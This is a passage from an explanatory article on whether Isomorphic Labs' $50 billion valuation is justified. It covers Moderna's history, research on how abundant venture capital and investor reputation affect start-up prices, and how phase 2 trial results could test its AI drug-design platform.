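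Moderna is the best example in favor of backing a platform. It raised $500 million in early 2018, when it had plans for dozens of mRNA drugs but no approved products. Its first product was a vaccine against Covid-19, a disease that did not exist when those investors bought their shares. Moderna was worth nearly $200 billion at its peak in 2021, but had lost more than 90% of that by 2025. An investor could have been right about the platform and still lost a lot of money by buying or selling at the wrong time.

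These four companies are not a representative sample, and only Moderna had a technology platform like the one Isomorphic claims to have. But their histories suggest that a huge round mostly gives a company time and the freedom to fail more than once. None of the four could have told investors much about whether the science worked.

### What plentiful money does to a price

The Series C came in a record year for drug-discovery start-ups, which had raised $23.2 billion by mid-November. When investors have more money to put into a limited number of promising companies, they bid up prices even if the companies have not improved. Gompers and Lerner (2000) estimated in *Money Chasing Deals?* that doubling the money flowing into venture funds raised start-ups' valuations by 7% to 21%. The higher prices did not appear to predict greater success.

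If plentiful capital had inflated Isomorphic's price by 21%, investors would normally have valued the company at about $41 billion instead of $50 billion. That would noticeably lower their returns, but it would not explain most of the price. The effect could be larger for Isomorphic, since few companies combine AI and medicine on this scale and many investors want shares in one.

The investors' fame could instead have lowered the price. Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, found that start-ups often turned down better offers from lesser-known investors, and that investors with strong reputations paid 10% to 14% less for their shares. Isomorphic needs a famous backer less than the young start-ups in that study did, but it may not have accepted the highest price on offer.

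Having plenty of cash can also make a company slower to abandon weak drugs. In a study of 235 cancer drugs, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) found that young biotech companies moved more drugs from phase 1 to phase 2 than established companies did, but had worse results in phase 2. Managers with only one promising drug probably did not want to give it up. The pattern was stronger in companies with a lot of cash. Isomorphic has plenty of cash, but it also has more than 20 programmes, so it should find it easier to abandon a weak drug, unless it feels pressure to show its new investors a trial quickly.

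### Should investors judge a platform by its first drug?

Sceptics often have different experience from investors. Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) placed investors among the advocates who expect AI to transform drug research, and many "grizzled drug hunters" among the cynics. Someone who has spent a career watching promising molecules fail in patients will want clinical results before paying $50 billion for a company.

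Dubach, a blogger who has written sceptically about the field, accepted that IsoDDE's improvements might be large enough that computation is no longer the main obstacle to drug design. The obstacle would then be phase 2 trials, where many drugs fail to work. Dubach called it "plausible but unproven" that better structures will lead to more effective drugs. He expected AI to make drug development somewhat cheaper and faster, but not to revolutionise it.

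Even that modest outcome could be valuable. Dubach cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could be worth $60 billion to $110 billion a year to makers of drugs and medical products. If Isomorphic captured 5% of that, it would gain $3 billion to $5.5 billion a year, and a $50 billion valuation would be 9 to 17 times that amount. But drug companies would try to keep the gains, and competing AI companies would push down the price of the technology.

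Investors who believe in the platform reply that the critics are judging Isomorphic by the wrong standard. The company says on its website that success "isn't just coming up with one medicine", but a systematic way to design many (Isomorphic Labs). The trade magazine GEN has also described billions of dollars going into whole platforms for drug discovery instead of single drugs. On this view, a failed first trial would be weak evidence against the platform, since most drugs fail, and Isomorphic should be judged by whether its drugs succeed more often than other companies' do.

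The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim very slow to test. Suppose 10% of ordinary drugs that enter trials reach the market, and Isomorphic's engine doubles that to 20%. If the company put 20 drugs into trials, it would expect four approvals instead of two. An ordinary company would get four or more by luck about 13% of the time, so even that result would leave some doubt. The trials would also take most of a decade and cost billions of dollars.

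Phase 2 results would test the platform long before any drug is approved. If several of Isomorphic's drugs, aimed at different targets, succeeded at well above the usual 29% rate, the case for the platform would be much stronger. If several failed because the molecules were toxic or did not reach the right tissue, the failures would count against the platform and could not be blamed on bad luck with one drug, because better design is supposed to solve those problems.
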